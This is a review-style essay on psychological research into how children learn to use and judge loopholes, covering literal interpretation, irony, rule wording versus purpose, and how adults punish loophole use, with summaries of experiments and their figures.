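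Jamaican children may use loopholes even though the study has no category for them. The interviewer asked about resistance in general, and a mother might not think of a technically obedient child as resisting, or might describe the episode as avoidance. One mother said that her twelve-year-old daughter had holiday quizzes to do for an exam and "kept trying to go around them", which could mean that she read the instructions cleverly or just put the work off. The Jamaican study also relied on mothers, who could report that a child had done the bare minimum only if they noticed, whereas the Canadian study questioned the children themselves, who knew when they had held back.

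So neither study can show whether children outside the United States start using loopholes at five or six, or whether they use them as often as American parents report.

Direct observation would avoid relying on parents' memories. *Flirting with resistance* describes a study by Kent, who analysed conversations at family mealtimes and found that young children sometimes take small, well-timed steps towards doing what a parent asked without doing it. Kent called this "incipient compliance" and argued that it lets a child stay in control without provoking a firmer demand. A boy who climbs into an empty bath and stays there with his Lego is doing something similar, except that he can also claim to have done what he was told. Recordings of family life could show when children first do such things and how often, but someone would still have to judge from a child's words and actions whether, for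 example, the boy in the bath knew that his father wanted him to wash.

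## Whether children know what was meant

A boy who sits in a dry bath with his Lego is using a loophole only if he knows that his father wants him to wash. He may think his father only asked him to get in. Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist whose five-year-old put a screen down on the table and kept watching, told BOLD that his son clearly knew what he meant. Ullman may well be right, but five-year-olds also take words literally when they have nothing to gain by it, so a child who has misunderstood a request will sometimes seem to be using a loophole.

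### How literally young children take words

The word "some" is the best-studied example. In a typical experiment, Kermit the Frog eats all the cakes, and a child judges whether it is right to say that "Kermit ate some of the cakes on the table". According to the review in *Early ERP Evidence for Children's and Adult's Sensitivity to Scalar Implicatures*, English- and French-speaking children between four and nine tend to accept weak words like "some" in their logical sense, which allows for "all". *Some Pieces Are Missing* reports that children in several experiments began to interpret "some" as adults do at age seven, and in easier tasks as early as four.

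A five-year-old whose mother says he can have some of the biscuits might therefore finish the packet in good faith, perhaps because he doesn't think of what she could have said instead. An adult who hears "some" can compare it with "all" and wonder why the speaker avoided the stronger word. *Knowledge mapping of the research on lexical inferencing* describes an experiment in which four-year-olds had trouble with "some" partly because they didn't know which words to compare it with. This would explain innocent mistakes about biscuits and popcorn, but not the boy in the dry bath, whose father said nothing about quantity.

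Irony is a broader test, because a listener who takes the words literally will misjudge the speaker's attitude. For *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children* (2021), Köder and Falkum played twelve illustrated stories to each of 183 Norwegian-speaking children aged three to eight. In one, a mother tells Emil to tidy his messy room. Emil either tidies it or leaves the mess, and his mother praises him, criticises him, or looks at the mess and says, "That's great! You have really tidied up!" The children then chose a happy or an angry face to show how she felt inside. When she was being ironic, three-year-olds scored below chance, four- and five-year-olds scored at about chance, and children of six and over mostly chose correctly.

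Other experiments give different ages. Zhao, Jiang and Gai (2026), in *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony*, told 168 children about a girl whose block house collapses when a boy adds a block. She tells him, "You did a great job." Six-year-olds recognised both her dissatisfaction and her criticism in 40.4 percent of their responses, and ten-year-olds in 83.3 percent. Children who missed both usually thought she meant the praise. Banasik-Jemielniak and Bokus (2019), in *Children's Comprehension of Irony*, found high scores among 231 Polish children aged four to six. The stories and questions differed, so these results don't establish the age at which children generally come to understand irony.

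Ingrid Lossius Falkum, a researcher on the Norwegian experiment, thinks that at around four children enter a literal phase that typically lasts several years. Rommetveit, in *Why do children take things so literally?*, describes what happens when a researcher says "Peppa Pig is in the basement", meaning a book about Peppa Pig. Five- and six-year-olds tend to take this as a statement about the pig herself, and defend their answer by pointing out that those were the researcher's exact words. Younger children seem to understand the remark better.

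The literal phase makes parents' reports harder to interpret, because it covers the age at which parents say loopholes begin. A child who insists on the exact words, and quotes them back when an adult objects, sounds much like a child using a loophole. The parents who gave five or six as the starting age may partly have been noticing that their children had become more literal.

Falkum thinks, though, that children in this phase can understand non-literal meanings but prefer a literal one when it is available. Children asked to point to "the head with the spaghetti" chose the picture that fitted the phrase as a metaphor, unless another picture fitted it literally. *Preschoolers' Comprehension of Functional Metaphors* similarly reports that preschoolers coped as well with "Clouds are sponges" as with "Clouds are like sponges".

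In the irony experiment, Köder and Falkum tracked children's eyes and found that even the youngest, aged three to five, looked more at the angry face during ironic praise than during sincere praise. The difference faded once they had heard the whole remark. Apparently they picked up the mother's displeasure from the situation or her voice but then took her words literally.

Requests may also be easier to understand than irony. The experimenters checked that each child understood what the parent in the story wanted, and replayed the beginning if they didn't. A child could therefore know that Emil's mother wanted a tidy room and still misjudge what she said about it afterwards. Children begin working out what other people want long before they are four. By 18 months, according to *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension*, they tend to correct a misunderstanding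 even when it got them what they wanted, which is the opposite of using a loophole.

### Telling a loophole from a mistake

If the boy in the bath misunderstood what was meant, he thinks he has obeyed, so he should expect no trouble. He should also be just as likely to sit in a dry tub on an evening when he was looking forward to a bath. If he is using a loophole, he should expect his father not to be pleased, and do it mainly when he would rather be playing. He could probably also think of another loophole if asked.

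The last three studies in *Learning Loopholes* tested versions of these predictions on children who heard stories about other children. In Study 2 the participants judged how much trouble a character would get into, in Study 3 they predicted what a character would do, and in Study 4 they invented loopholes.

Scientific American gives 140 as the number of children who invented loopholes, while BOLD gives fifty. The four studies had 733 participants in total, including 425 in the parent survey and 108 in Study 2, which leaves 200 for the other two. The numbers would add up if 140 children made predictions and 60 invented loopholes. Murthy and colleagues also reported 60 children in 2023 for what looks like the same inventing task.

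### How much trouble children expect

The 108 children in Study 2 were between four and nine. They heard stories based on parents' anecdotes and rated how much trouble each character would get into. In 2023, Murthy and colleagues, who wanted a baseline for testing language models, described an experiment with the same number of children, age range and number of stories, so the two reports probably concern the same children. Each child heard six of the twelve stories. The character complied in two, refused in two, and used a loophole in two. The children answered by choosing one of four coloured faces, which stood for no trouble, a little bit, some, or a lot.

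On average, the children expected a loophole to cause about 0.4 points less trouble than a refusal and 1.8 points more than compliance, where one point is the step from one face to the next. The difference from compliance is the better evidence that children know what was meant. If they had thought that the girl who piled her toys on the bed had done what her mother wanted, they would have rated her much like the girl who put her toys away, but they rated her much more like the girl who ignored her mother and kept playing.

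The smaller difference is harder to interpret because the stories didn't include the character's thoughts. Children might expect a loophole to cause less trouble than a refusal because it technically meets the request, or because they think the character made an honest mistake. In a 2021 pilot by Bridgers and colleagues, one nine-year-old considered both possibilities for a boy who switched to a PlayStation after his father told him to stop playing on his Xbox. The child said the boy would be in no trouble if he was confused, but in a little trouble if he did it deliberately.

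Children's laughter may also be a sign that they know what was meant. The children in Study 2 found loopholes funnier than either compliance or refusal. In the pilot, eight of the twenty children smiled or laughed at the loophole story, compared with one of twenty for each of the other stories. Ullman suggests that a loophole resembles a pun because it joins two things that don't go together, cooperating and not cooperating. A child who saw only obedience would have missed that joke, but children may have laughed simply because a boy playing with Lego in an empty bath is funny.

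The pilot's best evidence is how the children explained their ratings when the experimenter asked. The children were four to ten years old, lived in the United States or Britain, and each heard one story of each kind over Zoom. One said of a character who refused, "He didn't do what his mother said." Older children explained loopholes differently. One described a girl as "doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant". A ten-year-old said that a boy had got "around his dad's command", and a nine-year-old said of the boy with the PlayStation, "He could lie about being confused about what his dad meant".

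These children knew the difference between what the parent said and what the parent meant, and the nine-year-old also understood how a loophole could provide an excuse. Bridgers and colleagues report such explanations only from the older half of the group. Younger children may have understood more than they could explain, as children often do with irony. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, ten-year-olds recognised the criticism most of the time, but only about two in five of their responses included an adequate explanation.

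### What four-year-olds make of loopholes

The reports disagree about the youngest children.

| Report | Children | How the researchers compared ages | Loopholes against refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgers and colleagues, 2021 pilot | 20, aged 4 to 10 | Split into a younger and an older half at about age 6 | Less trouble in both halves, by 0.61 points among the younger and 1.16 among the older |
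| Murthy and colleagues, 2023 | 108, aged 4 to 9 | Looked for a steady change with age | Less trouble overall, by 0.39 points, with no detectable change with age |
| *Learning Loopholes*, 2025, as Scientific American reports it | 108, aged 4 to 9 | Reported four-year-olds separately | The same trouble at four, less trouble from five to eight |

The pilot is the easiest to reconcile with the 2025 result. Its younger half included children of just over six, so the five- and six-year-olds alone could have produced the difference. That half also had only ten children, who each rated one loophole and one refusal.

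The disagreement between the 2023 and 2025 reports is more puzzling, because if they describe the same children, it comes from the analysis. The oldest children may explain it. Dinerstein writes in *Following the Letter or Spirit*, a commentary on the 2025 article, that older children thought loopholes would bring as much punishment as refusing. If the difference in expected punishment appears at five and disappears by nine, a straight line drawn through all the ages could be almost flat. A test for steady change with age would then find nothing, even though four-year-olds and six-year-olds gave different answers. But Dinerstein gives no figures for this, and in the pilot the older half saw the largest difference between loopholes and refusals.

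It is also possible that four-year-olds are no different from five-year-olds. If the 108 children were spread evenly across the ages, only about 18 were four. Murthy and colleagues write that they excluded 30 of the 108, which would leave about 13 four-year-olds. With so few children, a difference of 0.4 points would be easy to miss. Finding a difference among the older children but not among the four-year-olds doesn't show that the two groups differ from each other.

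Even if the 2025 result is correct, it doesn't suggest that four-year-olds take requests literally. A child who did should confuse a loophole with obedience, because the character did what the words required, but these four-year-olds confused it with defiance. They seem to have realised that the parent wanted something else, and to have given the character no credit for keeping to the wording. They may not have understood that keeping to the wording could excuse anyone. Or they may have noticed only that the toys were still out, which would be enough to predict that the mother would be annoyed, without thinking about what she meant.

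### Predicting and inventing loopholes

In Study 3, children aged five and over heard whether the character agreed with the parent's instruction and then predicted what the character would do. By Dinerstein's account, the children predicted compliance 90 percent of the time when the character and parent wanted the same thing. When the two wanted different things, the children predicted compliance 46 percent of the time, and loopholes and refusals about 27 percent each.

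Loopholes made up at most 10 percent of the predictions when the character was willing, so they were at least two and a half times as common when the character wasn't. This is hard to explain if children think loopholes are mistakes, because a girl who misunderstands "put the tablet down" should misunderstand it whether or not she wants to keep watching. But predictions of refusal rose as well, so the figures show only that children see a loophole as something an unwilling child might do, not that they see it as a particularly good choice for someone who wants to avoid trouble.

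The inventing task requires more of children. In the version that Murthy and colleagues describe, sixty children aged five to nine met an experimenter over Zoom and heard three stories in which a character used a loophole. The experimenter explained that each loophole was "a little sneaky" because the character had technically done what the parent said, but not what the parent intended. The children then heard six new stories, and in each they had to help a character who wanted to be sneaky but didn't know how.

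The children gave 357 responses, of which 159 (45 percent) were loopholes, an average of 2.65 per child from six attempts. Older children produced more loopholes. Five-year-olds came up with refusals more often than loopholes, but by age eight children came up with loopholes more often. Dinerstein gives two examples of answers that are not loopholes, both for a character who has to eat her peas before she can have more pizza. She might openly refuse, or she might throw the peas away when her parent isn't looking.

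Throwing the peas away is sneaky, but it doesn't fit any reading of "eat your peas." A five-year-old who suggests doing this understands what the parent wants and has a plan for avoiding it, but hasn't found a second meaning in the words. Like the four-year-olds' ratings, this suggests that younger children have less trouble working out what the parent wants than how the wording could help them avoid it.

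However, the stories reveal much of the parent's meaning, so the task doesn't test whether children can work it out by themselves. After the mother says that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor, the narrator adds that the girl doesn't want to put her toys away. Even a participant who had taken the mother literally now knows that she was asking the girl to put the toys away. Participants also learn from the three worked examples how to find a loophole. An eight-year-old who does well has shown that she can find one once she knows the goal, the conflict and the kind of answer the experimenter wants. At home she would have to notice all of this herself.

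### The abilities behind a loophole

The boy in the bath has to know what his father wants, find another meaning in the words, and judge that using it will leave him better off than washing or refusing would. Knowing what his father wants is probably easy, since much younger children can infer people's goals. Finding another meaning is harder. Bridgers told Scientific American that between the ages of five and seven, children get better at drawing several meanings from one phrase and at understanding what a speaker intended.

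Between the ages of four and seven, children can also use what someone would gain or lose from an action to work out an ambiguous request, and they become less willing to help when helping is burdensome. But as Bridgers and colleagues point out, children in those earlier experiments could decline to help without real consequences. The boy in the bath can't, so the experiments reveal little about how a child handles a request that he dislikes but can't safely refuse.

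Planning an excuse takes second-order theory of mind, the ability to think about one person's beliefs about another person's beliefs. *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* says this ability matures at roughly seven. Parents gave an average starting age of 5.6 for loopholes, which would be surprisingly early if every loophole required the mature ability. But the boy can sit in the dry bath without having thought about what he will say when his father comes back. Perhaps children first learn that they can get away with more by keeping to the literal words, and only later learn to claim that they misunderstood.

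Children also get better at lying around this age. Laura Wagner, a developmental psychologist at Ohio State University who wasn't involved in the research, told Scientific American that lying and finding loopholes probably take similar skills. Bridgers suggested that the two might improve together because other abilities are developing in parallel.

To find out whether loopholes depend on any of these abilities, researchers would need to measure both in the same children. They could then check whether, among children of the same age, those better at thinking about other people's beliefs find more loopholes. In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues said they were exploring links between loopholes and theory of mind, language and self-control, but no published study seems to have established one. Broski's finding that autistic children start later is only indirect evidence, because it comes from comparing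 parents' reports across groups.

The closest study of this kind concerns irony. In *Understanding of ironic and literal utterances in 4–9-year-old typically developing children*, Oshchepkova, Kartushina and Kovyazina (2025) used a Russian version of the Norwegian stories with 267 children. They also tested each child's theory of mind, memory, self-control, understanding of emotions and storytelling. After accounting for age, they found that auditory working memory, measured by having children repeat sentences, reliably predicted how well children understood irony, but theory of mind and the other abilities did not.

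*Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts* cites an earlier study that did link children's understanding of irony to second-order theory of mind. Oshchepkova and colleagues could have missed a modest link, because each child heard only three ironic remarks. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that theory of mind explains loopholes just because both develop at about the same time. Memory might matter for loopholes too, since a child who wants to exploit her mother's exact words has to remember them.

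### From story characters to real requests

Participants in Studies 2 to 4 judged, predicted and invented what story characters would do. They didn't have to give up a tablet or a film themselves, or risk annoying a parent. How well a child invents loopholes for an experimenter over Zoom may therefore not show how often that child uses them at home. The parent survey asked about real behaviour, but it relied on parents to judge what their children had understood.

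To connect the two, researchers would need to give children real requests. Suppose an experimenter gives the same loosely worded instruction to 100 children who are happy to do what she wants and to 100 who would rather not. If 10 of the willing children do what the words say but not what she meant, the rate of honest mistakes is roughly 10%. If 40 of the unwilling children do the same, about 30 of those cases need another explanation.

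Some of those 30 children might not have used loopholes, either. A boy who badly wants to keep playing may seize on the first convenient meaning and never consider whether his father meant something else. That would be neither an ordinary mistake nor a deliberate trick, and it may be quite common among five-year-olds. Asking him afterwards whether he knew what his father meant wouldn't settle it, because he might think of the other meaning only when asked.

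Another approach would be to have a puppet respond to the same request before the child does. If the boy tells the puppet that it forgot to turn on the water, then climbs into the dry bath when his own turn comes, he almost certainly knows what his father meant.

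## How children judge the wording of a rule against its purpose

A boy who gets into the tub without washing may feel that he has kept to his father's rule, even though he knows his father wants him to wash. Whether other children agree depends on how much they care about a rule's wording and how much about its purpose. For example, a ban on running in a school hall covers a girl who runs when the building is empty, though she endangers nobody. It doesn't cover a boy who rides a scooter through a crowd, so he can use a loophole to keep to the wording while defeating the purpose. Most of the experiments with children, however, have been about cases like the girl's, in which someone breaks the wording of a rule without defeating its purpose.

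### Piaget and judging by results

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that until about seven or eight, children treat rules as facts about the world. To them, having a bath before bed is as fixed as the moon shining at night. The rule holds regardless of circumstances or intentions, so all that matters is whether someone kept it. They think a person who says something false without knowing it has told a lie and will be in trouble for it. Piaget attributed this partly to how young children think in general and partly to parents, who give many orders that children can't see the reasons for. He thought children learn to consider intentions by cooperating with other people.

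If Piaget was right, a young child should judge by a rule's wording and ignore its purpose. The child would consider a girl who runs in an empty hall just as guilty as one who runs into a crowd.

Piaget's best-known evidence was about accidents. Young children thought it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a tiny one on purpose, and according to Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, most children under about ten judged the well-meaning character naughtier. But the well-meaning character also did more damage, so a child who cared about both intentions and damage could give the same answer as a child who ignored intentions.

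In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) separated intent from outcome. At a science museum in Boston, they told each of 293 children aged four to eight one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt to do harm. In one pair of stories, Jack tosses a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, while Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. The children said whether each boy was naughty and whether he should be punished.

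Four-year-olds already gave intentions some weight. They condemned failed attempts 45 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for harmless behaviour in a preliminary study. They condemned accidents 59 percent of the time, but that rate fell by about 40 percentage points between the ages of four and eight.

The children also distinguished being naughty from deserving punishment. In their first answers, 53 percent of those asked about punishment would punish an accident, but only 34 percent of those asked about naughtiness called the character naughty. For failed attempts, 56 percent would punish the character and 77 percent called the character naughty. Four-year-olds didn't make this distinction, which appeared at five and grew until eight. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children first learn to judge naughtiness by intentions, and that this later makes them less willing to punish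 accidents.

These were the intentions of the person who acted, whereas a rule's purpose comes from the person who made it. Bregant (2018), in *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, points out that the two are largely unrelated. Someone who drives across a park to get an injured person to hospital has a good motive, but that motive is unrelated to why the park bans vehicles. A child could therefore be good at judging people's motives without ever considering what a rule is for.

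### Six library books and a big backpack

To find out whether children do ask, Bregant ran four experiments with children aged four to ten at a science museum in the American Midwest. Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw published this research in 2019 as *Crime but not punishment?*

In the first experiment, children watched an illustrated story about a library where no child may take home more than four books, because more than that won't fit into one backpack and books get lost or dirty. Anyone who breaks the rule has to stay inside at recess. Timmy takes six books, four for himself and two for a friend who is home sick. About half the children heard only this. The others also heard that Timmy had brought an extra-big backpack with room for all the books. He broke the wording of the rule in both versions, but with the big backpack he kept to its purpose.

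The experimenter asked whether Timmy should have to stay inside, whether he broke the rule, whether what he did was wrong, and whether the teachers would be mad at him. Children answered yes or no and then said whether they meant "maybe" or "definitely", which gave a score from 0 for "definitely no" to 3 for "definitely yes".

When Timmy didn't have the big backpack, all 39 children said he had broken the rule, and all would keep him inside at recess. When he had it, 34 of 37 said he had broken the rule, but only one would keep him inside. Bregant averaged the answers about recess, wrongness and the teachers' anger into a disapproval score, which was 2.62 without the big backpack and 0.34 with it.

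The difference was just as large among the 55 children who said Timmy had "definitely" broken the rule, which suggests that children didn't excuse him only because they thought he hadn't really broken it. Almost all of the children in this group who had heard about the big backpack thought he should go out to play, even though they had been told the penalty.

The other experiments tested different explanations. The table gives the children's yes-or-no answers, first for the version in which Timmy defeats the rule's purpose and then for the one in which he keeps to it.

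| Experiment | Children | What keeps the purpose intact | "He broke the rule" | "Punish him" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library books | 76 | A bigger backpack | 100%, then 92% | 100%, then 3% |
| Library books that stay clean | 65 | A bigger backpack | 100% in both | No percentages reported |
| Library books, two reasons | 99 | A different reason for the rule | 100%, then 94% | 100%, then 4% |
| Dessert night | 105 | No dessert the night before | 94%, then 64% | 79%, then 42% |

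Children may have excused Timmy because they expected his books to stay clean, so in the second experiment Bregant told everyone that they did. Timmy slipped in a puddle on the way home, and his books stayed clean either by luck or because the big backpack protected them. Among children who were certain he had broken the rule, disapproval was still 2.68 when he was lucky, compared with 0.40 when he had the big backpack.

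The third experiment kept Timmy's behaviour the same and changed the reason for the rule. Some children heard the usual explanation about lost and dirty books. Others heard that if children took too many, there might not be enough left for everyone else. Bregant counts this second purpose as intact because Timmy passed two of his six books to another child. It could be seen as violated, since all six books were still missing from the shelves, but only 4 percent of the children who heard this reason would punish him.

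The fourth experiment used a family rule. Timmy's parents want him to be healthy, so they let him have dessert only on dessert night, once a week. The evening after dessert night, he eats dessert at a friend's house. In one version he also had ice cream on dessert night, and in the other he skipped it, so he still has only one dessert that week. Children were again more lenient when he kept to the rule's purpose, but 42 percent still thought he should get in trouble.

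Bregant suggests that children were harder on Timmy here because he wanted the dessert for himself, whereas the extra books were for a sick friend. She also thinks some children may have doubted whether the rule applied at someone else's house. The rule's wording may have added to the doubt. It mentions that dessert night happens "one time each week", so a child could take the rule to be dessert once a week, which the Timmy who skipped his ice cream did not break.

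Older children were less sure than younger ones that this Timmy had broken the rule. They may have used the rule's purpose to decide what it covered, rather than thinking that he had broken it but should be excused. In the library stories, age made little difference to this judgment.

Bregant concludes that children become more lenient with age towards people who break only the wording of a rule. In the first experiment, though, 36 of the 37 children who heard about the big backpack rejected punishment, so the older children were mainly more certain. Older children were also harsher than younger ones when Timmy defeated the rule's purpose, which suggests that they weren't more lenient in general. The dessert experiment showed a similar trend towards leniency, but it was not statistically significant.

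Children this young rarely give results as clear as those for the library rule. Cushman and colleagues had to discard 28 percent of four-year-olds' responses because the children got the facts of a story wrong. Perhaps the pictures of books spilling out of a backpack made the reason for the library rule easy to see. The less clear dessert results are probably a better guide to how children judge rules at home.

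### Exceptions, authority and reasons

Earlier research had shown that young children can be flexible about rules. Bregant's review of it reports that preschoolers think hitting deserves more punishment than wearing pyjamas to school. They accept that a teacher could allow the pyjamas, but are more reluctant to say the same of hitting. Between the ages of four and eight, children also become more willing to accept breaking a moral rule if good will come of it.

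Big Think describes an experiment in which puppets broke promises for selfish or altruistic reasons. Three-year-olds treated the two kinds of excuse alike, but five-year-olds distinguished between them and mentioned obligations such as helping a friend with his homework. A child can make this sort of exception without thinking about what promises are for, since she only has to decide that something else matters more. Timmy's big backpack is a different sort of excuse because it deals with the problem the teachers were worried about.

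Children's judgments also depend on who wants the exception. In *Children's Understanding of Social Rules and Social Status*, Nobes and Pawson asked 129 children aged four to nine about adults and children who broke or changed rules. The participants thought both were less acceptable when a child did them than when an adult did. They judged a child who changed an adult's rule almost as harshly as someone who changed a moral rule. A girl might therefore see that the hall is empty and still think that only a teacher can allow running.

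*Preschoolers but not adults treat instrumental norms as imperatives* reports the results least like Bregant's. It concerns rules that normally apply only to people with a particular goal. For example, a recipe may call for beating the eggs first, but that doesn't apply to someone who isn't baking. Whether a person had the relevant goal made no difference to what preschoolers thought was permissible.

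This is closer to Piaget's picture, in which a rule holds whatever the circumstances. It may also fit Bregant's results better than it seems to, because permissibility is close to the question of whether Timmy broke the rule, and most of her participants also stuck to the wording when answering that question. They took the purpose into account when deciding on punishment. Older children may remain somewhat rigid too. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* reports that primary-school children considered moral rules less breakable than adolescents did, although the difference was small.

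### Four children in a school hall

Suppose a school bans running in the hall so that nobody gets knocked over. A child can follow or break the rule's wording, and can respect or defeat its purpose, which makes four combinations. Researchers don't seem to have tested this rule on children, so the table shows what children said about the closest stories researchers have used. The percentages come from Bregant's experiments. The comparisons of how much trouble a child would be in come from Bridgers and colleagues' stories about parents' requests.

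| Wording | Purpose | In the hall | Did the child break the rule? | Does the child deserve punishment? | How much trouble will there be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | She walks to class | No child data | No child data | The least |
| Broken | Kept | She runs when the building is empty | Yes: 92–100% for library books, 64% for dessert | Yes: 3–4% for library books, 42% for dessert | Teachers not very angry (library books) |
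| Kept | Defeated | He rides a scooter through the crowd | **No child data** | **No child data** | Less than for refusing, but much more than for complying |
| Broken | Defeated | He runs through the crowd | Yes: 100% for library books, 94% for dessert | Yes: 100% for library books, 79% for dessert | The most |

The evidence about the scooter is very limited and seems to come from a single group. *Learning Loopholes* asked how much trouble a character would get into, but not whether he had broken a rule or deserved punishment. Its stories also involved one-off requests, such as putting a tablet down, rather than standing rules with a stated reason. Laura Wagner, a psychologist at Ohio State, told Scientific American that this was the first time she had seen anyone look at children "genuinely exploiting loopholes".

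Bregant acknowledges that her experiments can't show whether children care more about a rule's wording or its purpose, because Timmy broke the wording in every story. She suggests testing how children judge a child who holds his hands in another child's face to annoy them and says, "I'm not touching you."

Children might say that the boy on the scooter hasn't broken the rule but should be punished anyway. Adults made roughly this distinction in a study described in *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023). But children's leniency towards Timmy doesn't show that they would do the same, because they would have to blame someone who, strictly speaking, didn't run, rather than excuse someone who broke a rule.

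Children may also learn to excuse people and to condemn them at different ages. When Cushman and colleagues looked only at the first story each child heard, older children were much more forgiving of accidents than younger ones, but no harsher about failed attempts. Similarly, with rules, a six-year-old might readily excuse the girl in the empty hall but still be unsure what to say about the scooter.

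### Purpose, harm and punishment

The library teachers made their rule to prevent harm, so a child who only considers whether the books will get dirty will judge Timmy much as a child who considers the rule's purpose would. We can't tell these children apart from the first experiment's results. The second experiment rules out actual damage as the explanation for children's judgments, but not the risk of damage, because the Timmy without the big backpack was careless and avoided damage only by luck.

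The youngest children disapproved less of this lucky Timmy than children their age had disapproved of him in the first experiment. Bregant thinks this may be because they knew no harm had been done. Two experiments at Michigan State University also suggest that harm matters a great deal at this age. *Unfairness isn’t morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* (DeJong, 2026) reports that four-year-olds may not see unfairness as clearly wrong unless someone points out the harm it does.

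The third experiment is the best evidence that children think about purpose. Timmy took the same six books for the same friend, and only the reason for the rule differed, so a child who ignored the reason should have judged him the same way in both versions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only the children who heard the reason about dirty books were also told that so many books won't fit into one backpack. Some of them may have been reacting to the danger to the books and not to what the teachers wanted to achieve.

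The dessert story has a different weakness. Children were not equally relaxed about one dessert and two, and concern about harm alone wouldn't explain the difference, because an extra bowl of ice cream does hardly any harm. But the story's rule includes the words "one time each week," so the children could have been counting desserts without thinking about Timmy's health.

Children's predictions of trouble are weaker evidence about purpose than any of these, because a child can predict that a mother will be cross without thinking the girl in the story did anything wrong. The same problem affects Bregant's disapproval score, which includes a question about whether the teachers would be mad. Children's answers to that question matched their answers about punishment and wrongness so closely that they may have used one answer to work out the others.

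A better test would change a rule's purpose while keeping the danger the same. Suppose one school bans running in the hall because children get knocked over, and another bans it because of the noise. A boy in socks runs silently through a crowd, which is equally dangerous in both schools. Children who consider only harm should judge him equally harshly in both, while children who consider the rule's purpose should judge him more harshly in the school that wants to prevent collisions.

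Even that test would tell the children why each school had made its rule, as Bregant's stories did. Parents often leave the reason out, and Bregant says it isn't clear how children work it out for themselves, or how often they try. Her third experiment suggests only that children can use a reason they are given to judge a case that the wording gets wrong, but that is still useful to anyone who makes rules. A teacher who says "No running, because people get knocked over" gives the class a way to see what is wrong with riding the scooter, even though the rule doesn't mention scooters. The boy may still ride it, but it will be harder for him to claim he thought it was allowed.

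## How adults judge and punish people who use loopholes

Adults expect using a loophole to cause less trouble than refusing, but most of that advantage disappears when the person using it is doing something immoral. Adults also often blame people even when they agree that no rule was broken. An example is a boy who rides a scooter through a crowded hall where only running is banned. Researchers have studied such cases much more with adults than with children.

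### How much trouble a loophole saves

In the 2021 paper that reported their parent survey, Bridgers and colleagues also asked 55 American adults to judge children in nine short stories. Each story had three possible endings, in which the child complied, refused or used a loophole. Each adult read three stories with each kind of ending, and rated on a four-point scale how much trouble the child would get into, how upset the parent would be, and how funny the parent would find it.

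The adults expected a loophole to cause 0.65 points less trouble than a refusal, and to leave the parent 0.68 points less upset. They also thought the parent would find it funnier than either a refusal or compliance. Children's estimates of the reduction in trouble ranged from about 0.4 points in the experiment with 108 children to 1.16 among the older half of the pilot, so adults and children don't clearly disagree about how much a loophole reduces trouble.

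Comments from the parent survey suggest why parents might be lenient about loopholes. Some parents said a loophole made them laugh, and credited it to "added brainpower". One parent said they couldn't really punish a child for something that people do all the time.

Adults expected a loophole to get a child into less trouble than openly disobeying the same request, but the amount of trouble also depended heavily on what the child did. In one story, a parent tells a child not to go outside alone, and the child goes out with the dog. Adults expected this loophole to get the child into more trouble than openly refusing to leave any popcorn in another story, presumably because worse things can happen to a child outdoors.

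Parents may be less upset by a loophole than by outright disobedience partly because they get a little of what they wanted. A girl who moves to the other couch has at least stopped jumping on the first one, and a boy who leaves three pieces of popcorn has left something. The ratings can't separate this effect from any leniency the children get for following the literal words.

Three further studies by Bridgers and colleagues, published in *Cognition*, looked beyond parents and children. They found that people mostly use loopholes on their equals and on those with power over them. This makes sense if people use loopholes as a substitute for refusing, since a manager who dislikes an assistant's request can usually just say no. But managers also receive fewer instructions from their assistants than they give, so they have fewer chances to use a loophole.

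Another of the studies found that people reliably tell loopholes apart from compliance and refusal. In the third, people expected loopholes most when goals conflicted and refusing had consequences. Both conditions seem necessary. An employee has no reason to pretend that "finish the report" meant only the first draft if they are happy to stay late or can safely decline.

### Bouncing balls and stolen packages

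Parece and colleagues predicted that using loopholes in moral matters would get people into at least as much trouble as defiance. They imagine a man who discovers his wife's affair and tells her, "I want you to stop seeing Bill." She leaves Bill and starts an affair with Ted, which seems more outrageous than a flat refusal.

They tested this with 360 American adults. Half read twelve neutral stories, in which nobody did anything immoral, and half read twelve moral stories, in which somebody did. In one of the neutral stories, Omar is bouncing a basketball in the kitchen when his housemate tells him, "Hey, no bouncing balls in the kitchen." Omar moves to the living room and bounces it there. In one of the moral stories, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch, and a friend tells him to put it back. Finn puts it back and takes a different package home.

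Other participants read versions in which Omar and Finn complied or ignored the request. All the characters were adults, and in half of the stories the person making the request had more power than the listener. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much trouble the listener would be in, and how angry and how amused the speaker would be. The table shows how loopholes compared with the alternatives.

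| Rating of the loophole | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble, compared with complying | 4.30 more | 5.06 more |
| Trouble, compared with refusing | 1.14 less | 0.25 less (could be chance) |
| Upset, compared with refusing | 1.28 less | 0.30 less (could be chance) |
| Humour, compared with refusing | 1.13 more | 0.15 more (could be chance) |

Even in the neutral stories, adults judged a loophole to be much closer to refusing than to complying. They rated Omar as being in about one point less trouble for moving to the living room than for refusing, but more than five points less for taking the ball outside.

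Refusals and loopholes both caused more trouble in the moral stories, but the increase was about 2.0 points for loopholes and only 1.1 for refusals. Loopholes therefore had less of an advantage over refusals because adults became harsher towards loopholes, not because they became more tolerant of defiance.

Besides differing in morality, Omar's and Finn's loopholes differ in how much they give the person who made the request. Omar's housemate gets a quiet kitchen, but Finn's friend gets nothing, because the neighbour is still missing a package. If people punish loopholes less partly because the speaker gets some of what he asked for, Finn's loophole should reduce his punishment very little, even if morality has no special effect.

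A better comparison for Finn might be the teenager in the opening example of *Skirting the Sacred*. Her mother tells her to put some headphones on, so she puts them on her head and keeps playing her music out loud. Nobody has done anything very wrong, but the mother gets nothing from this loophole either. If adults still judged the teenager more leniently for using a loophole, but not Finn, the explanation would more likely be moral.

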